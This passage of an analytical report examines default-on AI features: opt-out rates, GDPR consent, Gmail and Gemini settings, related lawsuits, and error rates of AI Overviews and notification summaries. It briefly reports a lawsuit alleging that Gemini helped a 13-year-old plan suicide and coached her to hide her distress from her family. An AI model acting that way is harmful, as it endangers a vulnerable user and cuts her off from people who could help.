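The opt-out rate can also change without any change in users' opinions. If the company in the first example told every user about the feature, the rate would rise from 1% to 4%. If it instead moved the control so that only 10% of the informed objectors could find it, the rate would fall to 0.25%. A product team that has to keep its opt-out rate low therefore has an incentive to make the control harder to find.

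Each share in the formula applies only to the people left after the previous step, so the awareness figure has to be for objectors, not all users. Objectors may well be more aware because they follow news about AI, in which case using a figure for the whole public would make objection look more common than it is. The formula also assumes that everyone who turns a feature off objects to it, but some people may only be saving storage space or trying out the settings. Apart from such cases, the opt-out rate is the minimum share of users who objected enough to act.

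### Measurements that would separate the two cases

A survey can estimate how many people object. Circana, a market research firm, found that 86% of American adults knew their devices could perform AI functions and that 35% did not want them, according to SlashGear's *New Report Shows Just How Few Users Actually Want AI*. The 35% is far above Firefox's 1%, but the two figures measure different things. Nearly two-thirds of those opposed said their devices already did everything they needed. This is closer to a lack of interest than to an objection, and people who feel that way may never bother with a switch. Privacy, which 59% mentioned, is a stronger reason to act. A useful survey would therefore name the feature, explain what it does and ask whether people want it on, want it off or don't mind.

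Surveys can also measure awareness. noyb (2025), a privacy group that was threatening Meta with legal action, commissioned the Gallup Institute to question 1,000 Meta users in Germany about the company's plan to train AI on their personal data. 27% had not heard of the plan. Only 40% of Instagram users remembered the notification in the app, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Only 7% wanted Meta to use their data this way, though noyb's summary does not separate the rest into those who objected and those who didn't mind. The group had an interest in the result, and training differs from a visible feature, but the survey shows that many users can miss an official notice.

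People may also use a feature without thinking of it as AI. In a survey of 2,000 adults for Samsung, which sells AI phones, Talker Research found that nine in ten used AI on their phones but only 38% realised it. The survey counted weather alerts and automatic screen brightness as AI, so the gap is probably smaller for chatbots and written summaries. Still, a person who does not know a feature is AI is unlikely to look for it under an AI setting.

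A company can learn more by sending different prompts to randomly chosen users. The table continues the invented example and gives the share of each group that would turn the feature off. The right-hand column shows the case where everyone already knows about the feature and can turn it off without effort.

| What the group receives | If 20% object | If 1% objects |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 1% | 1% |
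| A message that the feature is on | 4% | 1% |
| The same message, with a link to the switch | 10% | 1% |
| A question that requires a yes or no | 20% | 1% |

If the opt-out rate rises from one group to the next, awareness and effort were holding it down, and the size of each increase shows which mattered more. With 10,000 users in each group, the measured rate would rarely differ by chance from a true rate of 1% by more than about 0.2 percentage points. The prompt needs neutral wording and two equally prominent buttons, or the answers will partly reflect its design. Some people will also press a button just to dismiss the question, so it helps to check a few weeks later whether they have changed their minds.

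Opt-in uptake is the third useful measurement. Suppose 10% of users turn a feature on when it is off by default, and 99% leave it on when it is on by default. If the two groups are otherwise alike, about 89% of people keep whichever setting they are given. Only 10% have shown that they want the feature, and 1% that they don't. People who would like a feature may not hear about it or find the switch, so low uptake doesn't prove that users object to it. Google may be able to make this comparison for Gmail, whose smart features reportedly have different defaults in the United States and Europe. Differences between Americans and Europeans would affect the result, so it would be better to assign the default at random within one country.

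No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have combined these measurements for an AI feature. Mozilla has released an opt-out rate without a matching survey of its users, while Circana and noyb surveyed people's views without recording which settings they chose. Allcott and colleagues combined random assignment, recorded behaviour and a survey, but they studied search engines. A similar experiment on AI summaries could use mostly the same methods, and a company that controls the software could run it without paying anyone to install an extension.

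## Deciding whether leaving a feature on counts as consent

A low opt-out rate doesn't show that users have agreed to a feature. This matters most when software reads private material, because a company may then need permission.

Consent is a person's permission for something that would otherwise wrong them, such as an operation. To be valid, it usually has to be informed, specific, freely given and revocable.

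### Testing silence against four conditions

Informed consent means the person knows what they are agreeing to. Leaving a feature on is no evidence of this, because the person may have studied the feature or never noticed it. Many Meta users in noyb's survey had missed an official notice, and people who do read one can misunderstand it. Even the security company Malwarebytes misread Gmail's settings in November 2025.

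Consent is specific if it covers a particular use. Hawkins (2026), in *Gmail's AI Summaries Highlight A Growing Problem With Google's Gemini Expansion*, complained that anyone who wants Gemini in Google's documents and spreadsheets has to have it in Gmail too. Leaving Gemini on shows only that such a person wanted something in the package. A company can also add new uses after someone has turned a feature on. Google's Personal Intelligence feature lets Gemini and Search draw on a person's own data, such as their mail. According to Sattelberg (2026), in *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data*, Google will use Gmail and Photos data to target advertising at people who have the feature enabled. People who turned it on earlier to get better answers did not agree to that use.

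Consent is freely given if the person can refuse without being penalised. Ellis warned readers that disabling Gemini in Gmail would also disable other features. How much this matters depends on which features they lose. Losing AI drafting along with AI summaries is hardly a penalty, but no longer seeing flight times in the calendar is closer to one.

Revocability is the condition for consent that default-on features best meet, since many have an off switch. The switch still has to work, and TechSpot reported that some Gmail users needed several attempts to turn smart features off. Revocability also cannot replace the other conditions, just as being able to cancel a magazine subscription at any time does not mean a person ordered it.

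### The case for not asking

Spam filters and spelling checkers read private text without asking, and hardly anyone feels wronged. If software asked about every such function, people would soon click "yes" without reading, as many Europeans do with cookie banners, and would give the important questions no more attention than the rest.

Leaving a feature off is also a choice the company makes for its users. If 900 of 1,000 users would want a feature once they understood it, and nobody ever changes a setting, switching it on gives 900 people what they want, while leaving it off does so for only 100. Some users will also find that they like a feature only after they try it, as happened with Bing in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues. On this view, a good default is the one informed users would choose, and asking each of them adds little.

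Philosophers use the term "hypothetical consent" for what people would have agreed to if asked. Doctors rely on something like it to treat unconscious patients because those patients cannot answer, whereas software users can. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". The fact that people would have agreed to something may be a good reason to treat them that way, but it does not mean that they agreed.

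The spelling checker doesn't show that silence is consent either. It shows that some features are harmless enough not to need consent. A basic checker works on text the user is typing, can do so without the text leaving the computer, and usually leaves the user to accept or ignore its suggestions. The comparison becomes much weaker when a feature differs in any of these ways:

- It reads new data. A tool that checks the sentence on the screen has much less to work with than one that searches ten years of mail.
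- It sends data elsewhere. Google's Chrome browser has long offered a basic spelling checker that runs on the computer and an enhanced one that sends what people type to Google, which users have to turn on. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wants phones to have a permission that stops the built-in AI from reading a chosen app, like the existing permission for location, and a mode that keeps all AI processing on the device.
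- It acts. A user can ignore a suggested word, but cannot always recall an invitation that an assistant has sent.

The example of 1,000 users also assumes that both mistakes are equally bad. Someone who would have liked a summary and didn't get one has lost a little time and can turn the feature on tomorrow, but someone who didn't want a company's AI to process a letter from their doctor cannot undo it. So for a feature that reads private mail, the company would need more than a bare majority of informed users in favour. It would also need to ask informed users what they want, since a low opt-out rate doesn't show that.

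### What European law means by consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes". The data subject, the person the data is about, must agree to the processing of their personal data "by a statement or by a clear affirmative action". Under Recital 32, part of the law's preamble, silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent.

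Under Article 7 of the GDPR, a company that relies on consent must be able to prove that the user gave it, and must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. If silence counted as consent, companies could never meet the second requirement, because turning a feature off takes more effort than doing nothing.

The EU's Court of Justice applied the definition in *Planet49*, decided on 1 October 2019. Planet49 ran an online lottery in Germany. Its entry form had a box already ticked that allowed the company to place cookies on entrants' devices and follow their browsing for advertising. Entrants could untick it, but a German consumer federation argued that leaving it ticked was not consent.

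The court agreed. It reasoned that nobody can tell in practice whether a person who leaves a ticked box alone has agreed, since they may not have read the text beside it or even seen the box. It also held that pressing the button to enter the lottery did not count as consent to the cookies. By the same reasoning, a person who taps "Continue" to finish updating a phone has agreed to the update, but not necessarily to everything the update turns on.

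### Processing data without consent

*Planet49* concerned cookies, for which a separate EU directive generally requires consent. The judgment settles what counts as consent, but companies don't always need consent to process personal data. Consent is one of six legal bases listed in Article 6 of the GDPR, and a company needs only one of them. The table shows the three that makers of consumer software are most likely to use.

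| Legal basis | What the company has to show | Difficulty for automatic email summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, Article 6(1)(a) | The person took a clear step to agree | A default-on setting involves no such step |
| Contract, Article 6(1)(b) | It needs the data to provide the service the person signed up for | Email works without summaries |
| Legitimate interests, Article 6(1)(f) | It has a lawful interest, needs the data to pursue it, and the person's interests and rights do not outweigh it | Mail is private, and much of it comes from other people |

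Companies cannot extend the contract basis to AI features just by adding them to their terms of service. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice held that processing must be objectively indispensable to the service, and that it is not enough for the processing to be useful or mentioned in the contract. A summary that the user requests by pressing a button fits this basis much better than one that appears automatically.

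Legitimate interests are a more flexible legal basis. They can support a spam filter without consent, and they can also cover AI training. In May 2025 a consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop Meta from training AI on adult users' public posts. The court refused, finding after a preliminary examination that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. Few of the Meta users in noyb's survey had wanted this training, so a practice can survive a legal challenge even when it is unpopular and lacks consent.

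The Cologne decision is a weaker precedent for email, since it concerned posts that people had made public. When a company relies on legitimate interests, Article 21 also lets users object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Mail may also contain information about health, religion or sexuality, which Article 9 protects more strictly. Article 9's exceptions do not include an ordinary contract or legitimate interests.

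Whatever legal basis it relies on, a company must also follow Article 25(2), on data protection by default. Unless the person intervenes, it must process only the data "necessary for each specific purpose of the processing". This applies to how much data the company collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps them and who can access them.

Article 25(2) does not ban default-on features. An email service, for example, has to store mail by default to work. The difficulty is deciding what the purpose is. Delivering mail does not require an AI summary, but software does have to read the mail if its purpose is to produce summaries. The words "each specific purpose" suggest that a company cannot justify a default by choosing a purpose as broad as "improving the experience". Defaults that pass mail to an unrelated product look hardest to defend.

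A regulator who finds that users did not consent still has to check which legal basis the company claims and whether the company meets the conditions for it. The GDPR requires companies to tell people which basis they rely on, so the privacy notice is a good place to start.

### What Gmail's smart features read

Gmail has 3 billion users, according to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*. Google describes three smart feature settings on its page for administrators.

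| Setting | What Google may use | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Smart features in Gmail, Chat and Meet | Content and activity in those apps, to personalise the same apps | Sorting mail into tabs, suggested replies, parcel tracking |
| Smart features in Google Workspace | Content and activity across the office apps, to personalise those apps | Flights from Gmail in Calendar, personalised search, Gemini's summaries and drafts |
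| Smart features in other Google products | The same content, outside Workspace | Loyalty cards in Wallet, Personal Intelligence |

Google describes the settings as independent of one another, but many guides say that a single checkbox controls both Gemini's summaries and the sorting of mail into tabs. If Google's page is right, a user can give up Gemini and keep the tabs, but will also lose flights in Calendar and personalised search. It would be worth testing this on a real account before advising users, because Google's *Get an AI Overview in Gmail search* treats "smart features" as a single setting when it warns what turning them off will remove.

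The defaults are off for organisations based in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Japan, and on for those based elsewhere. This supports Jackson's account of the regional split, at least for organisations. An older Google page, *Turn on or off Gmail, Chat, and Meet smart features and personalization*, adds that in Europe and Japan, if the administrator had not chosen, a pop-up asked users to decide, which counts here as asking first.

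Google wrote on the older page that the settings help with "compliance requirements", but it did not name a law. The GDPR is an obvious candidate in the EU and in the United Kingdom, which kept its main rules after leaving. It cannot fully explain the regional difference, because Japan and Switzerland have their own privacy laws. Google's caution also does not prove that the law required it, since a company may choose a safe default to avoid a court case. But the regional difference does show that Google can run Gmail with these features off until a user turns them on.

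An account's settings may not match the default a company states. Brinkmann (2025), in *Gemini in Gmail may have been enabled by default*, found smart features turned on in one of his accounts, although Google had said they were off for users in the EU. He may have accepted them years earlier and forgotten, and one account is not enough to show that Google's description is wrong.

### The confusion of November 2025

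On 19 November 2025 Dave Jones, who makes technology videos, warned on X that Gmail had automatically opted users in to letting it read their messages and attachments "to train AI models". The post reached 7.9 million people, according to PPC Land's *Gmail denies changing AI data settings amid user privacy backlash*. Malwarebytes published a similar warning the next day.

Google replied on 21 November that it had not changed anyone's settings, that smart features had existed for many years, and that it did not use Gmail content to train Gemini. A day later Malwarebytes corrected its article, *Gmail can read your emails and attachments to power “smart features”* (2025). In the revised version, the company accepted that scanning mail to run a feature is different from training a model on it. It blamed the misunderstanding partly on Google's vague new wording and on how suddenly the settings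 had appeared to users.

Jones and Malwarebytes were wrong about training, as far as anyone outside Google can tell. But Google's reply did not address everything users might object to. Brinkmann pointed out that Google had built Gemini into the smart features during 2025. A company can change what a setting allows without changing the setting itself. Someone who accepted smart features to sort their mail never gave specific consent to Gemini.

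Sources also differ on whether the features were opt-in. Malwarebytes wrote that Google maintained they were opt-in, but Google's page for administrators describes them as on by default outside the regions it lists. The first statement may apply to personal accounts and the second to organisations, or different people may have seen different screens.

In *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, Google promises not to train the models behind Gemini and Search on Workspace data "without permission". But if people with personal accounts choose to share their data for Personal Intelligence, Google may use it for training. Google also promises on that page not to use Workspace content for advertising, a promise to weigh against the change that Sattelberg reported. Users who want to rule out both uses therefore have reason to check Personal Intelligence as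 well as the smart features.

### *Thele v. Google*

In *Thele v. Google*, filed in California in November 2025, two Google users alleged that Gemini had been opt-in until Google switched it on for all Gmail, Chat and Meet accounts on or around 10 October (National Law Review, *SILENT SWITCH?*, 2025). They relied mainly on the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967, which prohibits recording confidential communications without the consent of everyone involved (Insurance Journal, 2025). Google denied wrongdoing.

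Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July 2026 but allowed the plaintiffs to amend it. In US federal courts, people can sue only if they have suffered a concrete injury, a requirement known as standing. Wise found that the plaintiffs had described what Gemini could read but had not identified any of their own data that it had read or used. They had also not noticed any sign that it had done so, such as targeted advertisements or personalised suggestions, as quoted in Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026).

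Wise also refused to consider an order against future use, partly because the plaintiffs could remove the risk by turning the feature off. Wen, a litigator writing on a law firm's class-action blog, expects the decision to matter for other privacy claims about AI.

Wise did not decide whether a default-on setting is consent, and the ruling shows how hard it is to bring that question before an American court. Users generally don't know which messages Gemini has processed, though Google does. A working off switch also helps the company, because a user who has found it can no longer claim to be at risk, and most of those who haven't will never sue. European law puts more of the burden on the company, which must be able to show that it complies, and a regulator can investigate without waiting for a user to prove harm.

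Google's new use of Gmail data for advertising might give some users the evidence that the plaintiffs lacked. But it applies to people who have Personal Intelligence enabled, and Google can argue that they agreed. In the latest reported step in the case, the plaintiffs filed an amended complaint accusing Google of turning the feature on by default while presenting it as opt-in (MLex, *Gmail users files amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration*, 18 August 2026).

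### People who write to the user

The account holder's setting also applies to what other people write to them. A woman in Berlin who has refused every AI feature can write to a friend in Chicago whose Gmail summarises the message. She has no setting to prevent this and may never find out. Choosing a more private app does not fully solve the problem, because the recipient can still allow AI access without the sender's consent. EFF found that Gemini can read and summarise notifications from encrypted apps such as Signal on Android phones if the recipient allows it.

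One reply is that letters belong to the people who receive them. A manager may ask a secretary to summarise the post without consulting the senders. This is a good defence of a summary that the software makes for the recipient and then discards, especially if it never leaves the device, as Apple says of its notification summaries. It does not justify a company keeping the message or training on it, since a secretary who copied the post for their own business would be abusing the job.

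In a 2013 case about Google's scanning of Gmail for advertising, a federal judge in California refused to find that people without Gmail accounts had agreed to the scanning merely by writing to people who had them. The plaintiffs in *Thele* are account holders, so their case does not directly test this point.

*Ambriz v. Google* comes closer, because it concerns callers to companies that use Google's AI in customer service. In February 2025 a federal court in California let the case proceed, holding that a provider can count as an outside eavesdropper if it has the "capability" to use the conversations for its own benefit, according to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025). Capability was not enough in *Thele*, but that court was deciding whether the plaintiffs had been harmed, while the *Ambriz* court was deciding who counts as a third party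 under the California law. Google was again asking for dismissal in September 2026, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026).

### Children

A young child cannot judge what an AI feature does with their data, so an adult has to decide. If an online service offered directly to a child relies on consent, the GDPR requires a parent's authorisation for children under 16, though countries may lower that age to 13. On a school computer, however, an administrator usually decides.

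Eight parents challenged this arrangement on 1 December 2026 in a federal lawsuit in Texas on behalf of 11 children. They want Google to remove Gemini from its school products or, failing that, to keep it off unless a parent gives verifiable consent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Parents sue Google to force Gemini out of US classrooms*). They are not asking for money. Their lawyers say the proposed class includes millions of people (Tech Justice Law, 2026, *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting*).

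Google answered that it gives "schools and educators control". The parents believe the decision belongs to them, and they also dispute that schools have control. They allege that administrators struggle to find all the switches and that some learned of changes from the press. If that is true, even the schools were not giving informed consent. Letting parents decide would also have drawbacks, because a teacher could not easily plan a lesson around a tool that only half the class is allowed to use.

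Parental consent would not answer every objection, because a product that is dangerous to children remains dangerous even if a parent consents to it. In a separate lawsuit filed on 4 November, lawyers for a 13-year-old girl allege that she never sought out Gemini, which appeared in Google Search on her school Chromebook, and that it then helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family. The claims include defective design and failure to warn (EdTech Law Center, *Emma v. Google*, 2026).

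### Employees

In *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays*, Alamo (2026) pointed out that each employee decides alone whether to keep Gmail's new AI features for threads about clients and payroll. Alamo advised business owners to make the decision for everyone.

An owner cannot fully control employees' smart feature settings, because an administrator can choose the default but employees can override it in either direction. This protects an employee who wants to refuse, although AI may still summarise their messages in a colleague's inbox. An employer who has promised clients to keep their mail away from AI cannot keep that promise through this setting alone.

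Asking staff for consent instead is risky for European employers. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, says employees are unlikely to consent freely in most cases because they may fear the consequences of refusing. An employer will usually need another legal basis, and has to tell staff what the software reads. It also has to decide whether to keep the default setting. According to Google, if an administrator never opens the settings, smart features stay on for a whole company in Chicago but off for one in Paris.

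## Estimating how many people meet a rare failure

A default affects how many people see a feature's mistakes, as well as whether they agreed to the feature. A tail failure is an error that is rare per use but may be serious when it happens. The number to expect is the product of three figures:

*failures = users × uses per user × failure rate*

Multiplying the first two figures gives the exposure, which is the number of times people encounter the feature's output, whether or not they asked for it. Switching a feature on for everyone can increase exposure many times over without changing the failure rate.

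### A worked example

Suppose a feature that summarises email is on by default for 50 million people, who each see two summaries a day, for a daily total of 100 million. Before launch, the company ran 10,000 independent tests and found no serious failures.

This is a good result, but it doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If each summary has a probability *p* of failing, the probability of passing *n* tests in a row is *(1 − p)^n*. When *n* is 10,000, a feature that fails more than about 3 times in 10,000 has less than a 5% chance of passing every test. The general shortcut, called the "rule of three", is that after *n* tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

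At a rate of 3 in 10,000, 100 million summaries a day would contain 30,000 failures. If the feature had been opt-in and 3% of people had turned it on, the same use per person would produce 3 million summaries and at most 900 failures a day. The table repeats the calculation for tests of different sizes.

| Tests without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Failures a day if on for everyone | Failures a day if 3% opt in |
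|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | up to 300,000 | up to 9,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | up to 30,000 | up to 900 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | up to 3,000 | up to 90 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | up to 300 | up to 9 |

To support the same limit of 900 failures a day for the default-on version, the company would need about 333,000 tests without a failure instead of 10,000. Testing that was sufficient for an opt-in release may therefore be far too limited for a default-on one.

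These figures are upper limits, and the real number of failures could be much lower or even zero. The calculation therefore doesn't show that the feature fails 30,000 times a day, or that it never fails. It also assumes equal use, but people who turn a feature on probably use it more than average. If they used it five times as much, the opt-in limit would be 4,500.

### What the calculation leaves out

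The formula gives a wrong film time the same weight as a wrong drug dose, so an auditor should apply it separately to each serious kind of failure. This often leaves far fewer relevant tests. If only 200 of the 10,000 test emails were about medicine, the failure rate for medical emails could still be 3 in 200, or 1.5%, even if none of those tests failed.

The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent. A model that misreads one email will probably misread others like it. If the company had made its 10,000 tests by rewording 500 emails, the tests might count as little more than 500 independent ones, and the limit would rise to 600,000 failures a day.

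Failures can also cluster, because one model can give the same wrong answer to everybody who asks about the same event, whereas doctors make different mistakes from one another. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran trending searches through Google for 40 days. Overviews appeared on 13.7% of these searches overall, but on 32.1% on the day of the Artemis II moon launch. Clustering does not change the average number of failures, but it makes the worst days worse. One advantage is that a company that finds a shared error may be able to correct it for everyone at once.

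Tests can differ from real use. Testers tend to write clear questions, while real users paste in half a conversation or leave out important details. Random tests also don't measure how the model performs when an attacker looks for inputs that make it fail.

### How often AI Overviews are wrong

The best-known accuracy figures for AI Overviews come from Oumi, an AI start-up that tested the feature at the request of the *New York Times*. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions compiled by OpenAI, and had AI models grade the overviews. According to Search Engine Land, Oumi ran 4,326 searches, and the share of correct answers rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026. Google switched the overviews from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3 between those dates.

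Search Engine Land also calculated that Google, which handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, could be giving tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That volume is about 570 million searches an hour, and 9% of them is 51 million. But the calculation assumes that every search produces an overview. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment with American desktop users in which about 42% of searches produced one. At that rate, the figure would be 22 million, and at the 13.7% rate for trending searches, it would be 7 million.

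Even these lower figures use an error rate from deliberately difficult questions, while many real searches are as simple as looking up a shop's opening hours. A 1% error rate on ordinary searches would still produce about 0.8 to 2.4 million wrong answers an hour, but nobody outside Google has published the rate for a representative sample of real searches.

Google said the study had "serious holes", The Decoder reported. It objected that SimpleQA contains some wrong answers and does not resemble what people search for, and said it preferred its own fact-checked version. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3% of each other on the two versions. This largely answers the objection about wrong answers, but not the one about realism, because Google's version uses the same kind of question. Oumi also sells tools for building models like the one it used to detect unsupported claims,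 so it had an interest in finding many of them.

Oumi found that 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. According to The Decoder, the share of correct answers that readers could not fully verify from the links rose from 37% to 56% between the two rounds. Oumi may have missed support elsewhere on the cited pages, because it compared the overviews only with the passages that Google's links pointed to.

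Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used more natural searches and checked the full text of the cited pages. They collected 7,583 overviews in March and April 2026, split them into 98,020 claims, and had an AI model compare each claim with its sources. The sources did not support 11.0% of the claims. That figure includes 7.0% that no cited page mentioned and 2.7% that a cited page contradicted. On the remaining unsupported claims, the sources disagreed with one another.

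The true share of unsupported claims is probably lower. The researchers did not check the social media posts or videos that some overviews cited. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in those overviews, the share would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts had also changed by the time the researchers saved the page. The sample was skewed towards sport, which made up about half of the searches.

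Such figures depend heavily on whether they count claims or whole overviews. Although 89% of claims had support, 58% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim, because an overview typically contains about a dozen claims. A company and a critic could each truthfully cite the figure that suits them.

### Health answers

In January 2026, The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* reported that an AI Overview had wrongly told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which experts called "really dangerous". Another overview gave normal ranges for liver tests without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity, so someone with a worrying result might have thought it was normal.

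Google then removed some of the overviews, as Gregory (2026) reported in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reported that it removed them only for specific phrases about liver tests. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* noted that slightly reworded searches could still produce an overview. Google would not discuss individual removals, but said it acts when overviews lack context or break its policies. Blocking a phrase does little about a shared error, because people can ask the same question in many ways.

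Google has also said that overviews "will inform people when it's important to seek out expert advice". In a later article, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory reported that Google was playing down its warnings that the medical advice might be wrong.

The Guardian's examples show that serious errors happen, but not how often, because reporters look for bad answers. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) provide a rate in *Does the Citation Matter?*. Between 16 and 18 September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, and got an overview for 96.4% of them. Doctors had written a marking scheme for each question, with points for what a good answer should include and penalties for misleading or harmful statements. An AI model, GPT-4.1, marked the answers. In a check on 3,000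 examples, it agreed with doctors slightly more closely than the doctors agreed with one another.

The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy, and 89% of the points they lost were for leaving something out, not for saying something false. More worryingly, for 2,065 questions doctors had named a particular inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made such a claim. One claim to avoid was a recommendation to check the blood of a patient on a drug every two weeks, when the drug could become toxic within days.

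The overviews did better on emergencies, referring people to care with the right urgency in 94.9% of 413 cases and failing to do so in about 21.

The 22.2% figure covers only questions where doctors had expected a particular mistake, so it cannot be used in the exposure formula as the failure rate for all health searches. HealthBench questions are also much longer than most searches, averaging 44 words, but the main conclusions held when Agnoli and colleagues repeated the analysis on the shorter questions.

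In the two academic studies, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that sources supported 94.8% of health claims, while Agnoli and colleagues estimated 56.7%. The first figure comes from only 74 overviews, produced by trending searches, and the two teams used different software to judge support. It is also unclear how much support matters for accuracy. Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews with well-supported statements were no more accurate than the others, and that those citing no sources scored about the same. Readers may therefore learn less from checking the links than they expect.

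### Comparing overviews with ordinary results

Google's ordinary results also contain bad medical advice, so the harm from AI Overviews is only what they add. The overviews' sources and the ordinary results differ little in quality. Agnoli and colleagues found that the top five ordinary results scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources on four of six credibility measures. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that the overviews' sources were more credible than the first page of results as a whole, but slightly less credible than the top three. The findings are compatible, and the top few results are the fairer comparison because people rarely read further down.

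However, a credible website can still give a wrong answer, and Agnoli and colleagues did not mark the ordinary search results against the doctors' schemes. There is therefore no figure comparable to their 22.2% for searches without an overview, which might do better or worse.

Google's older answer boxes, called Featured Snippets, are not a safe standard of comparison either. They prominently display passages that Google takes from web pages, and users have no more control over them than over AI Overviews. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, examined 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care and concluded that health information of this kind needs stronger quality controls.

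### Apple's false headlines

In December 2024 some iPhones displayed a false notification, apparently from the BBC, saying that Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the killing of an American health insurance executive, had shot himself. Apple Intelligence had produced the headline while condensing several notifications into one. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, recorded another case on his blog, in which a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had become "Netanyahu arrested".

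Silicon UK's *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors* reported that the BBC complained. Apple first promised to make clearer which notifications were AI summaries, then in January 2025 suspended the summaries for news apps, starting with iOS 18.3. It kept them for other kinds of app, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News*. Silicon Republic reported that Apple also decided to warn users that the feature was a beta and could make mistakes, put summaries in italics, and let people turn them off for a single app from the lock screen.

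These errors appeared while Apple Intelligence was still opt-in, so Apple learned of a serious fault before iOS 18.3 switched it on by default. This supports releasing such features in stages.

Apple's response depended on someone noticing the errors. The BBC could compare the notification with its own headline and had a reputation to defend. If a phone's summary misstates a message from a landlord or a school, the recipient may never open the original, and the sender won't see the summary.

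Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, similarly argues that when AI medical advice harms someone, there is no record outside the company that runs the system, and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences. Public incident records depend heavily on journalists. For example, the OECD incident monitor's entry *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026) was based on a news article. The number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to the number of failures.

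### News answers from AI assistants

Later in 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a larger study of AI and news, with the BBC. In June and July, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, evaluated more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news.

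The study found significant problems in 45% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%, according to beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*. ASIS International reported that 81% had at least a minor problem. The 20% is the most useful figure for estimating false answers, because the other two can include answers that are correct but name the wrong source. Gemini did worst, largely because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants.

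This evidence applies only indirectly to default-on features. The journalists asked assistants questions, whereas an AI Overview or a notification summary appears without a request and usually has a narrower task. Broadcasters also compete with AI assistants for an audience and want regulators to act, so they may have judged the answers strictly. The evidence is still somewhat relevant because Google and Microsoft also offer Gemini and Copilot inside their other products.

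The models have improved since these tests. The BBC found significant problems in 51% of answers in its earlier study, published in February 2025, and in 37% in the later one. The error rate of AI Overviews fell from 15% to 9% in the four months between Oumi's two rounds. These improvements are a good reason not to apply an old error rate to a current product.

A lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer errors. If the rate falls by 40% while the number of AI overviews doubles, the number of wrong answers rises by 20%. Rarer failures are also harder to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, a company needs about 3 million tests without a failure.

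### Who meets the errors

When a feature is on by default, its errors also reach people who never chose to consult an AI. These people may be less wary than chatbot users and may not realise that AI wrote what they are reading.

People seem to check AI Overviews very little. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They very rarely opened the overview's sources. The study was observational, so part of the difference in clicks may arise because overviews appear on questions that need fewer clicks.

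Agarwal and Sen dealt with this problem by assigning people at random. They recruited 1,065 Americans through an online research site in January 2026 and had them install a browser extension. For two weeks, the extension hid AI Overviews from 374 of them and left Google unchanged for 396, while the rest used Google's chatbot-style AI Mode. On searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it clicked on 0.38 outside links per search, compared with 0.61 for people who could not. In a later summary, Agarwal (2026) put the reduction at 39.8%.

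More than 95% of people in both groups said they had noticed no change to their search page or weren't sure. Many people evidently pay little attention to whether an overview is there, so they are less likely to treat its text with special caution.

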